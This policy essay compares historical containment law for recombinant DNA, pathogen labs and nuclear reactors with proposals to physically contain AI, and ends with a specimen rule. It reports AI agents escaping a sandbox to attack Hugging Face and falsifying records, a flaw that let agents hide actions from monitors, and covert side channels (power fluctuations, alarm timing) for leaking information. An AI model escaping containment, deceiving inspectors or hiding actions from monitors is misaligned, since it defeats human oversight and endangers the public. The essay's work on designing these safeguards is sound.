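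The policy is also easy to reverse. OpenAI intends to train offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. If OpenAI restored access, outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether it had a sound technical reason or was responding to a rival whose agents had become better at using live websites. OpenAI says it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, so it does sometimes accept a commercial loss, but it has made no promise about how large a loss it would accept.

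Outsiders also have few ways to check that the isolation works. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the review, but another company could refuse one, and LawAI warns that competition might make a developer less open about its incidents.

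OpenAI itself doesn't claim that voluntary measures are enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A company that has already paid for isolation has a motive to want its competitors to pay as well, but that doesn't count against the proposal. A developer can afford to keep its models isolated for longer if its rivals have to meet the same standard.

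## What happened when laws required physical containment of other hazards?

For decades, governments have required physical containment for genetic engineering, dangerous pathogens and nuclear reactors. In each field, regulators had to decide what containment each kind of work needed, who would inspect it, and what procedures the people inside had to follow.

### Genetic engineering under two sets of rules

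Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In a typical experiment, they put a gene from another species into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. By 1973, some researchers worried that the technique might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. They called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and in 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to continue safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, issued guidelines in 1976 that built on the meeting's recommendations.

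The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment.

| Level | The building | The people |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches | Keep the doors closed during experiments and clean work surfaces daily |
| P2 | Similar to P1, with a steam sterilizer in the building | Admit only people who know about the hazard, and never pipette by mouth |
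| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, and safety cabinets | Admit only people the work requires, and leave laboratory clothing inside |
| P4 | A separate or completely isolated area with airlocks, sealed openings for pipes, and treatment of waste and exhaust air | Change clothes on entry, shower at every exit, and work through gloves in airtight cabinets |

The scheme also had levels of biological containment, which used microbes that survive poorly outside a laboratory. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that scientists could weaken a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to submit data to the NIH on how well the weakened strain survived.

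The sealed room for AI also combines walls with a property of the system inside them, in this case myopia, but myopia in a trained neural network is much harder to measure than the survival of bacteria.

Each institution had a biosafety committee to oversee its own experiments, and the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, which gave the agency considerable power over universities. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, an institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, including those the NIH didn't fund.

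The NIH had no such power over companies. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended a law extending the guidelines to private industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. None came to a vote in the full House or Senate. From 1980, the guidelines instead included a section on voluntary compliance, under which companies could register their biosafety committees and ask for advice.

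### What companies did when compliance was voluntary

Most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). According to Talbot, 51 companies had registered their committees with the NIH by 1983. Companies also asked for permission to grow recombinant organisms in volumes above 10 liters, as the guidelines required federally funded laboratories to do. Some of these requests were for large-scale production of human insulin and growth hormone.

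In its 1981 report, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested several reasons for this cooperation. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also wanted to avoid a federal law. Drug makers already had to take similar precautions to keep their products pure, so complying was fairly cheap for them. The office worried more about companies that might enter the field later, when a law no longer seemed likely and they would be under more pressure to catch up.

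Even with willing companies, the arrangement was weak. The NIH's advisory committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, although it had been reviewing large-scale projects since September 1979. Companies could withhold information as trade secrets. NIH staff could visit some factories, but nobody could penalize any violations they found. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve projects that it had no authority to control. In 1979, the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of mandatory compliance at institutions without NIH funding, but the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare kept it voluntary.

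The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had broken the guidelines, but with so little monitoring, it might not have found any if they had. Federally funded laboratories had three known violations, none of which threatened health or the environment. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) describes one in which researchers in California put the rat insulin gene into bacteria that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material when they realized their mistake. The office concluded that so few violations could mean either that the system worked or that people were not discovering or reporting them.

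The NIH was also an awkward regulator, since its job was to promote medical research. Its director said publicly in 1980 that it must not become a regulator.

### What companies did when the law bound everyone

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions.

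The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff. They also had to test workers for escaped organisms, including in their intestines, and report any unusual illness. P3 experiments had to use weakened microbes, and the ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3. A city committee reviewed proposals, visited laboratories, and had to set up a way for laboratory workers to report violations.

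The fine was $200 a day, or only $73,000 for a full year. The stronger penalty was that the city's health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance also required the city committee to approve any later NIH decision to lower an experiment's containment level before anyone in Cambridge could rely on it.

In 1981, the council extended the law to large-scale commercial work. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the new version required annual inspections and made companies and universities share the cost of the enforcement staff. One council member argued that the public should not have to pay for the sake of private profits.

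Biotechnology companies still opened in Cambridge under its recombinant DNA rules. Biogen, then a young company, did so in 1982. The Harvard Crimson's *Biotech Hub Expands* quotes its co-founder Walter Gilbert as saying it chose the city because Cambridge "already has a discipline about how to handle recombinant DNA". According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), the city once left the rules out of its published bylaws by mistake, which made them inactive, and Biogen wrote to remind officials to put them back. *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports that more than 40 companies were doing recombinant DNA work in the city by 2000.

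Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the local rules helped the industry. According to the MIT article, he reasons that investors would fund exciting research, but a bank lending for a factory wanted to know that the city would still allow the factory to operate in ten years. A clear law gave the bank that assurance. Other towns in the area passed similar laws, later with the industry's support.

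This is good evidence that a strict local law doesn't have to drive an industry away, but Cambridge had unusual attractions. Many of the scientists worked at its universities, and some had founded the companies. Scheffler also found that some companies, mostly in California, looked for places with weaker rules. And the law was fairly cheap to obey, since Biogen had to build a laboratory anyway. A company whose product worked only outside the laboratory would have had less reason to stay.

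### Rules that became looser

The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. A 1977 workshop concluded that the common laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen. In 1981, the NIH exempted most experiments with that strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. By then, scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

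The strict initial rules did not become permanent by default, partly because of the revision procedure. From December 1978, anyone could propose a change, the NIH had to publish it for comment, and the advisory committee discussed it in public. Research on the risks went on at the same time.

But the NIH also stopped monitoring most experiments centrally. In November 1980, it abolished a document in which institutions had described their riskier experiments and certified that they complied. This was a reasonable way to reduce paperwork if the experiments were safe, but it also made violations harder to discover.

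Recombinant DNA research turned out to pose little hazard, so its history can't show whether the containment would have prevented a disaster. Escapes of known pathogens are a better test.

### Laboratories for dangerous pathogens

The four P levels resemble today's biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. BSL-4 laboratories handle viruses such as Ebola. Staff either keep the viruses inside sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply, and they shower before leaving. The laboratory filters its outgoing air and sterilizes its waste.

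US law adds duties for anyone who holds a "select agent", a listed pathogen or toxin that could cause severe harm. The regulations require a laboratory to register with the government, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks people against criminal and other records before they can have access to the agents. Staff receive training every year. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for problems afterwards. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release.

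Two British accidents show that containment can fail even after officials have inspected it. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and later died. The official inquiry, led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter, reported in 1980 that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through a service duct. The route is still disputed, and a court acquitted the university when the health and safety regulator prosecuted it.

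The inquiry's criticism of the oversight holds whatever the route was. A government advisory group had visited the laboratory twice and let the work continue, although the building fell well short of the proper standard. Some staff had no special training. World Health Organization inspectors also found the facilities inadequate. The head of the laboratory, who was hurrying to finish his research before the laboratory closed, had told them that the amount of work was falling when it was actually rising.

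In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in Surrey. The strain matched one in use at a site that a government-funded research institute shared with Merial, a vaccine company. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains on the way to the final stage of waste treatment. Heavy rain had probably helped the virus reach the surface, and construction vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site.

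The laboratories had elaborate safeguards, but the drain was also part of the containment, and nobody had maintained it properly. The institute owned the pipe, Merial also used it, and the two disagreed about who should maintain it. Iain Anderson's official review in 2008 criticized letting the government's agriculture department license and inspect the site when it was also a major customer of the institute. The government later moved inspection to the Health and Safety Executive. The NIH had a similar conflict of interest in the 1970s, though with far less serious results.

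Nobody knows how often pathogens escape from laboratories. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2024) draws on journals and news reports to identify 309 people who caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes, including three of the SARS virus and two of foot-and-mouth disease. Blacksell and colleagues warn that relying on public reports biases the results. The true totals are probably higher, since laboratories don't publish every accident. The review can't give a failure rate because it doesn't include how many laboratories handled each pathogen or for how long.

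### Reactors and a leak that engineers can measure

US rules for nuclear power plants require a containment building around the reactor. Criterion 16 of the federal design criteria calls for "an essentially leak-tight barrier" that lasts as long as accident conditions require. Other criteria cover the valves that must close the pipes passing through the containment wall.

The phrase "essentially leak-tight" would be hard to enforce on its own, so each plant's license sets a maximum leak rate, typically 0.1 percent of the building's air per day at the pressure expected in a serious accident. Engineers pump air into the building, measure how much escapes, and separately test the seals and valves. An inspector can then compare the result with the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses the people who operate the reactor and stations inspectors at the plants.

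On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Some hydrogen burned inside the containment building, but the building stayed intact. A presidential commission estimated that about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped and expected the health effects of the radiation to be very small.

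The commission blamed the accident largely on people, including the operators, those who had trained them, and the regulator. Workers had also left two valves in a backup cooling system closed after a test. The containment itself was not completely shut. As at Pirbright, the weak point was the pipes, which carried contaminated water into a neighboring building. Most of the escaping radioactivity reached the air from there.

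The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment building. Its operators had disabled safety systems during a test, and its design made it unstable at low power. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that the accident released 1,760 petabecquerels (about 48 million curies) of radioactive iodine. That is roughly three million times the amount released at Three Mile Island.

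The containment building accounts for only part of that difference. The explosion at Chernobyl was so violent that a Western containment building might not have survived it, and at Three Mile Island much of the iodine stayed dissolved in water. Containment can also fail, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami cut the power for cooling, three reactors melted down and their containment leaked. Still, Three Mile Island is strong evidence that a containment building can prevent a disaster after both the equipment and its operators have failed.

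### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Several features of these rules would be useful for any hazard. Graded containment levels let biologists work with harmless microbes at an open bench and reserved the expensive buildings for dangerous microbes. Regulators could take away a license, which mattered more in Cambridge than the fine did. Inspection worked best when the inspector had no stake in the work and did not have to rely on the laboratory's own account of it. An AI developer could also learn from Pirbright that every pipe, cable and storage drive crossing the boundary needs an owner who has to maintain it.

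The leak standard is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and a rule lets 0.1 percent of that amount out each day. A thief would need 1,000 days to copy the model, so the limit gives some protection against theft. But 0.1 percent of a terabyte is a gigabyte, enough for well over 100 million words of text, and an AI could send instructions to an accomplice in just a few words. Unlike the harm from radioactive iodine, which depends largely on how much gets out, the harm from a message depends on its content and who receives it. In this respect AI is closer to a biological hazard, since a few virus particles can start an epidemic.

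Pressure testing also relies on the hazard not looking for a way out. Air leaks through holes in much the same way during a test as during an accident. A pathogen can multiply and evolve, but it doesn't study the building, deceive an inspector or wait for a careless employee, all of which a capable AI might do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified some of their records. A scientist misled the inspectors at Birmingham, and inspectors of an AI facility might have to guard against deception by both the scientists and the AI.

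Testing is still useful. OpenAI used its own agents to search for weaknesses in its isolation, and they found many. But a more capable model might find weaknesses that those agents missed. A containment building that passed its test last year will probably pass this year if nobody has damaged it, whereas the hazard from AI changes each time a developer trains a new model.

For the same reason, the way the NIH relaxed its guidelines may be a poor precedent for AI. Biologists worked with the same strain of *E. coli* for years, so each safe experiment gave them some evidence about the next one. Thousands of safe sessions with one AI model would be much weaker evidence about a successor that can plan further ahead. A regulator could still relax the rules for the older model, because its abilities would stay roughly the same unless someone gave it better tools.

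AI differs most from these other hazards in its product. A reactor's electricity leaves through a wire that carries no radioactive material. A company that makes insulin in bacteria can kill the bacteria, purify the insulin and test each batch before selling it. Both industries can separate the product from the hazard. An AI's useful product is information, which is also its means of causing harm. In the water company's pump software, for example, the valuable code and a hidden flaw may be in the same file, and nobody has a filter that reliably separates them.

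In 2011, two research groups made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The viruses stayed in their high-containment laboratories, but the scientists wanted to publish how they had made them. A US advisory board first asked them to leave out the details, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. That decision depended on people judging whether the knowledge was worth the risk, not on airlocks and filters. The operator of a contained AI would have to make the same judgment about every answer the AI gave.

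## What would a containment rule say, and how far does current law go?

The AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly deal with theft, disclosure and accident reporting. They largely leave developers to decide how strongly to isolate an AI. Several American proposals would give officials more say in that decision, and one would require high-risk systems to pass tests in isolated facilities.

### What the law requires now

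Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is mainly a duty to secure the model's weights, and a well-guarded data center with an internet connection could satisfy it. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, which might copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's work, and lists sandboxes among the countermeasures. The Code therefore calls for isolating the AI, but a sandbox is the weakest of the four degrees of isolation.

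Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents, though LawAI doubts that this covers every escape. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a disrupted power grid or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies out its own weights, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. LawAI thinks the clearer reason to report the attack was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

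California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The developer chooses what to promise on both points. It must also report critical safety incidents, but LawAI points out that theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. An attack on another company by agents that escaped a sandbox will often not meet the definition.

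New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A developer could promise either an air gap or a sandbox in its framework.

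Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which secures model weights or isolates the models.

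After an escape, American prosecutors might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI considers it plausible that the act could apply, but courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and a company's responsibility for its agents.

### What the proposals would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also include an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release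 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A regulator with such powers could require isolation before it let a model proceed.

Some proposals use "containment" in another sense. In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended "risk-containment protocols", which are procedures for shutting a model down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have the US Department of Energy develop "containment protocols" from the results of its own tests. Officials would have to decide what to include in those protocols.

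Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closer to physical containment because it would require high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The isolation would cover only the tests, so a model could have trained for months on a connected cluster before it arrived.

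Campaigners and researchers have proposed going further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would prohibit an AI from escaping its designated environment. If the regulator considered access to an outside network unsafe, it could also forbid that access, even if the developer had authorized it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare AI licensing with the licensing of nuclear reactors and list air gaps among the safety features developers would need.

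### Which systems, and from what stage?

The simplest threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, ControlAI would require a license from the same point, and SB 53 applies from 10²⁶. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so it would know by then whether it needed a special building.

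Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach exceeded 10²⁶ operations. It also expects more efficient training to produce smaller models that are more capable than today's best. LawAI therefore proposes that incident reporting cover every foundation model a frontier developer makes. That scope would be too broad for containment, because isolating a harmless model costs far more than filing a report.

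The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, would cover a system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A containment rule with the same exceptions would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

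A rule based on tested capability would match the danger more closely. The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for pathogens and nuclear facilities. However, a model can be tested only after it has been built, and testing is one of the times it most needs containment. A cautious rule would place every large new model at the highest level until test results justified a lower one.

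The drafter must also decide when the containment duty begins. Pretraining carries less risk than the later stages, so the rule could start when the developer first rewards the model for its actions or lets it use tools. Starting at public release would be too late for a model the company already uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such an assessment could also establish how much isolation the work needs.

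### Banning an agent or containing it

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, which Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell published in *Science* in 2024, proposes deciding which AI systems to regulate by how they choose their actions. It covers long-term planning agents, which make plans and prefer the one they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen gave reinforcement learners with distant goals as the main example.

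The paper proposes that nobody should build such an agent if it could escape human control. Cohen argues that no test can be both safe and convincing. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape is unsafe because it may take it, and a fake opportunity is unconvincing because a sufficiently capable agent may recognize the test and behave well so that the testers release it.

To apply the ban, the law would define long-term planning agents, and regulators would list the abilities that might let one escape. They would then estimate the computing resources and kind of training needed to produce those abilities. Developers could not build planning agents above that level until researchers could verify that the agents were safe. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems.

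Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a more accurate imitation is still only about as capable as a person. He described the chatbots of 2024 as hybrids that got most of their strength from imitation, with only weak reinforcement learning on top. Reinforcement learning has since become a major stage of frontier training, so the exemption might cover few of today's leading models.

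A containment duty would let the developer build the agent as long as the agent stayed inside approved walls. Inspectors would examine the building, whereas those enforcing the ban would examine the training method and amount of compute. The two rules also suit different agents. The argument for a ban is strongest for long-term planners, and walls alone give little protection against them. BoMAI, the myopic agent in the sealed room, would probably fall outside the *Science* paper's definition of a long-term planner if its episodes were short.

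A legislature could therefore ban the most capable long-term planners and require containment for myopic agents. It would still have to decide how to classify trained models whose planning horizon nobody knows. Treating them as long-term planners would be safer but would extend the ban to most of the industry's best products.

The *Science* proposal is narrower than some others. A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, while the paper's ban depends on the state of safety research. Common Dreams reports that Amodei opposes any halt to development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

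### Prescribing walls or limiting leaks

A design standard would specify features of the facility, such as an air gap, metal shielding and a filtered power line. Inspectors could easily check for these, but the standard would become outdated as engineers learned more, and a company could meet every requirement and still leave a gap that the drafters had overlooked. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) suggests requiring that people control the power to AI chips through switches that are not completely digital, so that software could not take over the controls. This requirement should take longer to become outdated.

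A performance standard would limit how much information gets out. It might allow one bit to leave by unapproved channels during an eight-hour episode and let engineers decide how to achieve this. Meeting that limit in the earlier example of vibrations across a 1,000-hertz range would require masking noise about 42 million times as powerful as the remaining signal. Long projects would also need a limit for the whole run. A 100-day training run lasts as long as 300 episodes, so under the per-episode limit alone it could leak 300 bits, or about 60 letters.

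Inspectors can measure leaks only through channels they know about, for example by sending a test signal down the power line and seeing how much comes out. The rule could require basic features, such as an air gap, and also set a measured limit for each known channel. A company with a better design could ask an independent laboratory to confirm that it worked as well as the required features.

The limit cannot apply to the AI's useful answers. A 500-word report has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits in ordinary computer storage. If staff released that report after the episode, they would release thousands of times as much information as the AI could have leaked during it.

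Someone therefore has to review each answer before it leaves the facility. The operator is a poor choice, because the AI has just spent hours trying to win the operator's approval. A rule could require two reviewers who took no part in the episode and read the output before speaking to the operator. A proof that simple software can check might pass quickly, while program code would need tests on a disconnected machine. Advice would be the hardest to review, because reviewers can't test it in these ways and it might persuade them too.

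Review also becomes expensive as output grows. Suppose a company's agents write a million lines of code a day and a reviewer can examine 300 lines an hour. The company would need 417 full-time reviewers, or 833 if two people had to read every line.

### Inspections and penalties

Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, federal examiners would work inside AI companies with full access to their models and facilities. The SAFE AI Act would also use government staff, but Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. A permanent examiner could notice an employee connecting a forbidden cable, which an inspector who visited once a year would probably miss.

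Developers should have to report any breach of the boundary, even a harmless one. Some federal drafts move in this direction. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft bill, unlike the state laws, would count an event as a critical safety incident even if it caused no actual harm. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control and unauthorized access to the weights as incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

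Fines may be too small to make anyone build a containment facility. Biometric Update considers the 2025 bill's minimum of $1 million a day high enough to affect even the largest companies. But if isolating a $40 billion training site costs an extra $10 billion, as in the earlier rough estimate, a company could pay that fine for 27 years before spending that much. It would take almost 14 years at the Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day, and 500 days at its maximum of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

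The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, much less than $10 billion. The power to suspend a license would be more effective, because the company would lose use of the site.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by going to a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the harm threshold is a poor test for a containment breach, because the regulator needs to act when the barrier fails and may not yet know how much damage the AI could do.

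### What the operator can agree to

A sealed room would also have to comply with employment and safety law. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Workers cannot waive this duty by signing a consent form. Federal rules also require that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times. The sealed room's doors open only after air has filled the vacuums around it, so the employer would probably need an exemption. To get one, it would have to show that its arrangement was equally safe.

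The explosives would be almost impossible to justify under these rules. An employer who installed them would have deliberately created a lethal hazard. A false alarm that killed someone could lead to a homicide charge, and the victim's consent is generally no defense. The space shuttle is a partial precedent, since it carried explosives that a safety officer on the ground could set off if it veered towards a populated area. But the shuttle was a government program, and a person had to give the order. A legislature could create an exception for the sealed room, but it would have to defend allowing a machine to kill an employee when a seal leaks.

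It might be better to remove the explosives. If the pressure rose, the system could instead end the episode, set the remaining rewards to zero and cut the computer's power. A myopic agent would then gain nothing from breaking the seal, as long as the cut-off worked before anything outside could affect its rewards. This would protect less well against a leak, but the room would be much easier to get a permit for.

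Consent would still matter for the remaining risks, including manipulation by the AI. The operator should be a volunteer who can refuse an assignment without losing their job and can end an episode at any moment, which the design already allows. The rule could also limit how long each episode lasts and how many a person does in a month, since a longer conversation gives the AI more opportunity to persuade.

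An operator who has a heart attack may be unable to use the exit control. A monitor could raise the alarm if the operator's pulse became dangerous, but the timing of the alarm would carry information, about 9 bits if it could sound in any of the 480 minutes of an eight-hour episode. The system should therefore end the episode before it alerts anyone outside. It would also have to let air in quickly enough for rescuers to reach the operator in time, because a delay of a few minutes can be fatal in a cardiac arrest.

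Searches at the door could find a storage device or a written note. If the government required the searches, they would have to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules under which railroads tested workers' blood and urine without a warrant after accidents, because of the danger to the public. The same reasoning might justify limited searches that operators knew about in advance.

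A search cannot find what the operator remembers, so the rule would need to require a debriefing. Staff could record what the AI recommended and ask the operator not to act on it until reviewers had finished. A complete ban on talking about the episode would go too far, because the operator must be able to report unsafe conditions. A confidential line to the regulator would allow such reports and limit who heard any message the AI had persuaded the operator to pass on.

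### Constitutional objections in the United States

Developers would probably argue that a containment rule restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They discuss a 1990s case in which the government required a license to export an encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech, but Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as not extending this to code that only gives instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

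A requirement to run a computer behind an air gap mainly regulates conduct, so it should be easier to defend than a requirement to review the AI's output. Mark and Scher believe the First Amendment likely also protects text that people create with a language model. If an official had to approve the text before anyone could publish it, a court might consider this a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs.

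Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if it has proper procedures. They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A drafter could therefore limit output review to specific dangers, leave ordinary decisions to the company's own reviewers, and set a short deadline with a quick appeal to a court. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

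A federal agency probably couldn't impose containment under its existing powers, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for a rule of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for three sets of rules, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. A developer could train and replace several models in that time.

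Mark and Scher consider due process a smaller obstacle, but they advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Otherwise, a company that had spent billions on a site might claim a right to finish its training run. Surprise inspections could also face a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer refuses entry. Congress could reduce this problem by making access for inspectors a condition of the license.

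### A specimen rule

A rule that follows from these choices might read:

1. No one may train a covered model by reinforcement learning, or let it use tools, outside a licensed facility. A model is covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations or if tests show that it can break out of a standard sandbox.
2. The facility must have no network connection to the outside. During a session, each known unapproved channel may carry at most one bit in eight hours.
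3. No output may leave until the session has ended and two people who took no part in it have approved the output. Anyone inside may end the session and leave at any time.
4. The developer must report every breach of the boundary within 24 hours. The regulator may suspend the license immediately, subject to review by a court within 14 days.
5. The regulator must lift these duties for a model if the developer proves, with evidence that outsiders can check, that the model is safe without them.

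A developer training a frontier model could pretrain it in an ordinary data center but would need a licensed facility for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's current arrangement might not qualify, since it may not be air-gapped.

The one-bit limit would be very hard to meet at this scale. Suppose a site's power use fluctuates at random by about 1 megawatt. Over a 1,000-hertz frequency range, any deliberate fluctuation that reached the public power lines would have to be smaller than about 155 watts. Batteries and filters would have to reduce the swing of more than 9 megawatts in the earlier example by a factor of about 60,000. The regulator might have to accept a looser limit for training sites than for a sealed room.

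The third clause also has a problem, because the main output of a training run is a file of weights that no reviewer can read. The rule would need an exception to let the developer move weights between licensed facilities on encrypted drives.

**A company's internal coding agents.** Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the rule would cover these agents even if the company never sold access to them. But a company might try to license its whole internal network as one facility. Thousands of employees would then work inside the boundary and leave it every evening. The drafter could prevent this by limiting the number of people in a facility or requiring everyone to go through the same review process when they leave.

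The term "session" is also hard to apply, because an agent may work for weeks without a natural stopping point. If the regulator limited sessions to eight hours, a company running about 30,000 agents at once, the number Anthropic says it runs, would have to stop each one three times a day. Reviewers would then have to approve the code before it went into any product. Some companies would accept these stops and reviews for their most valuable research and use less capable models, which the rule doesn't cover, for routine programming.

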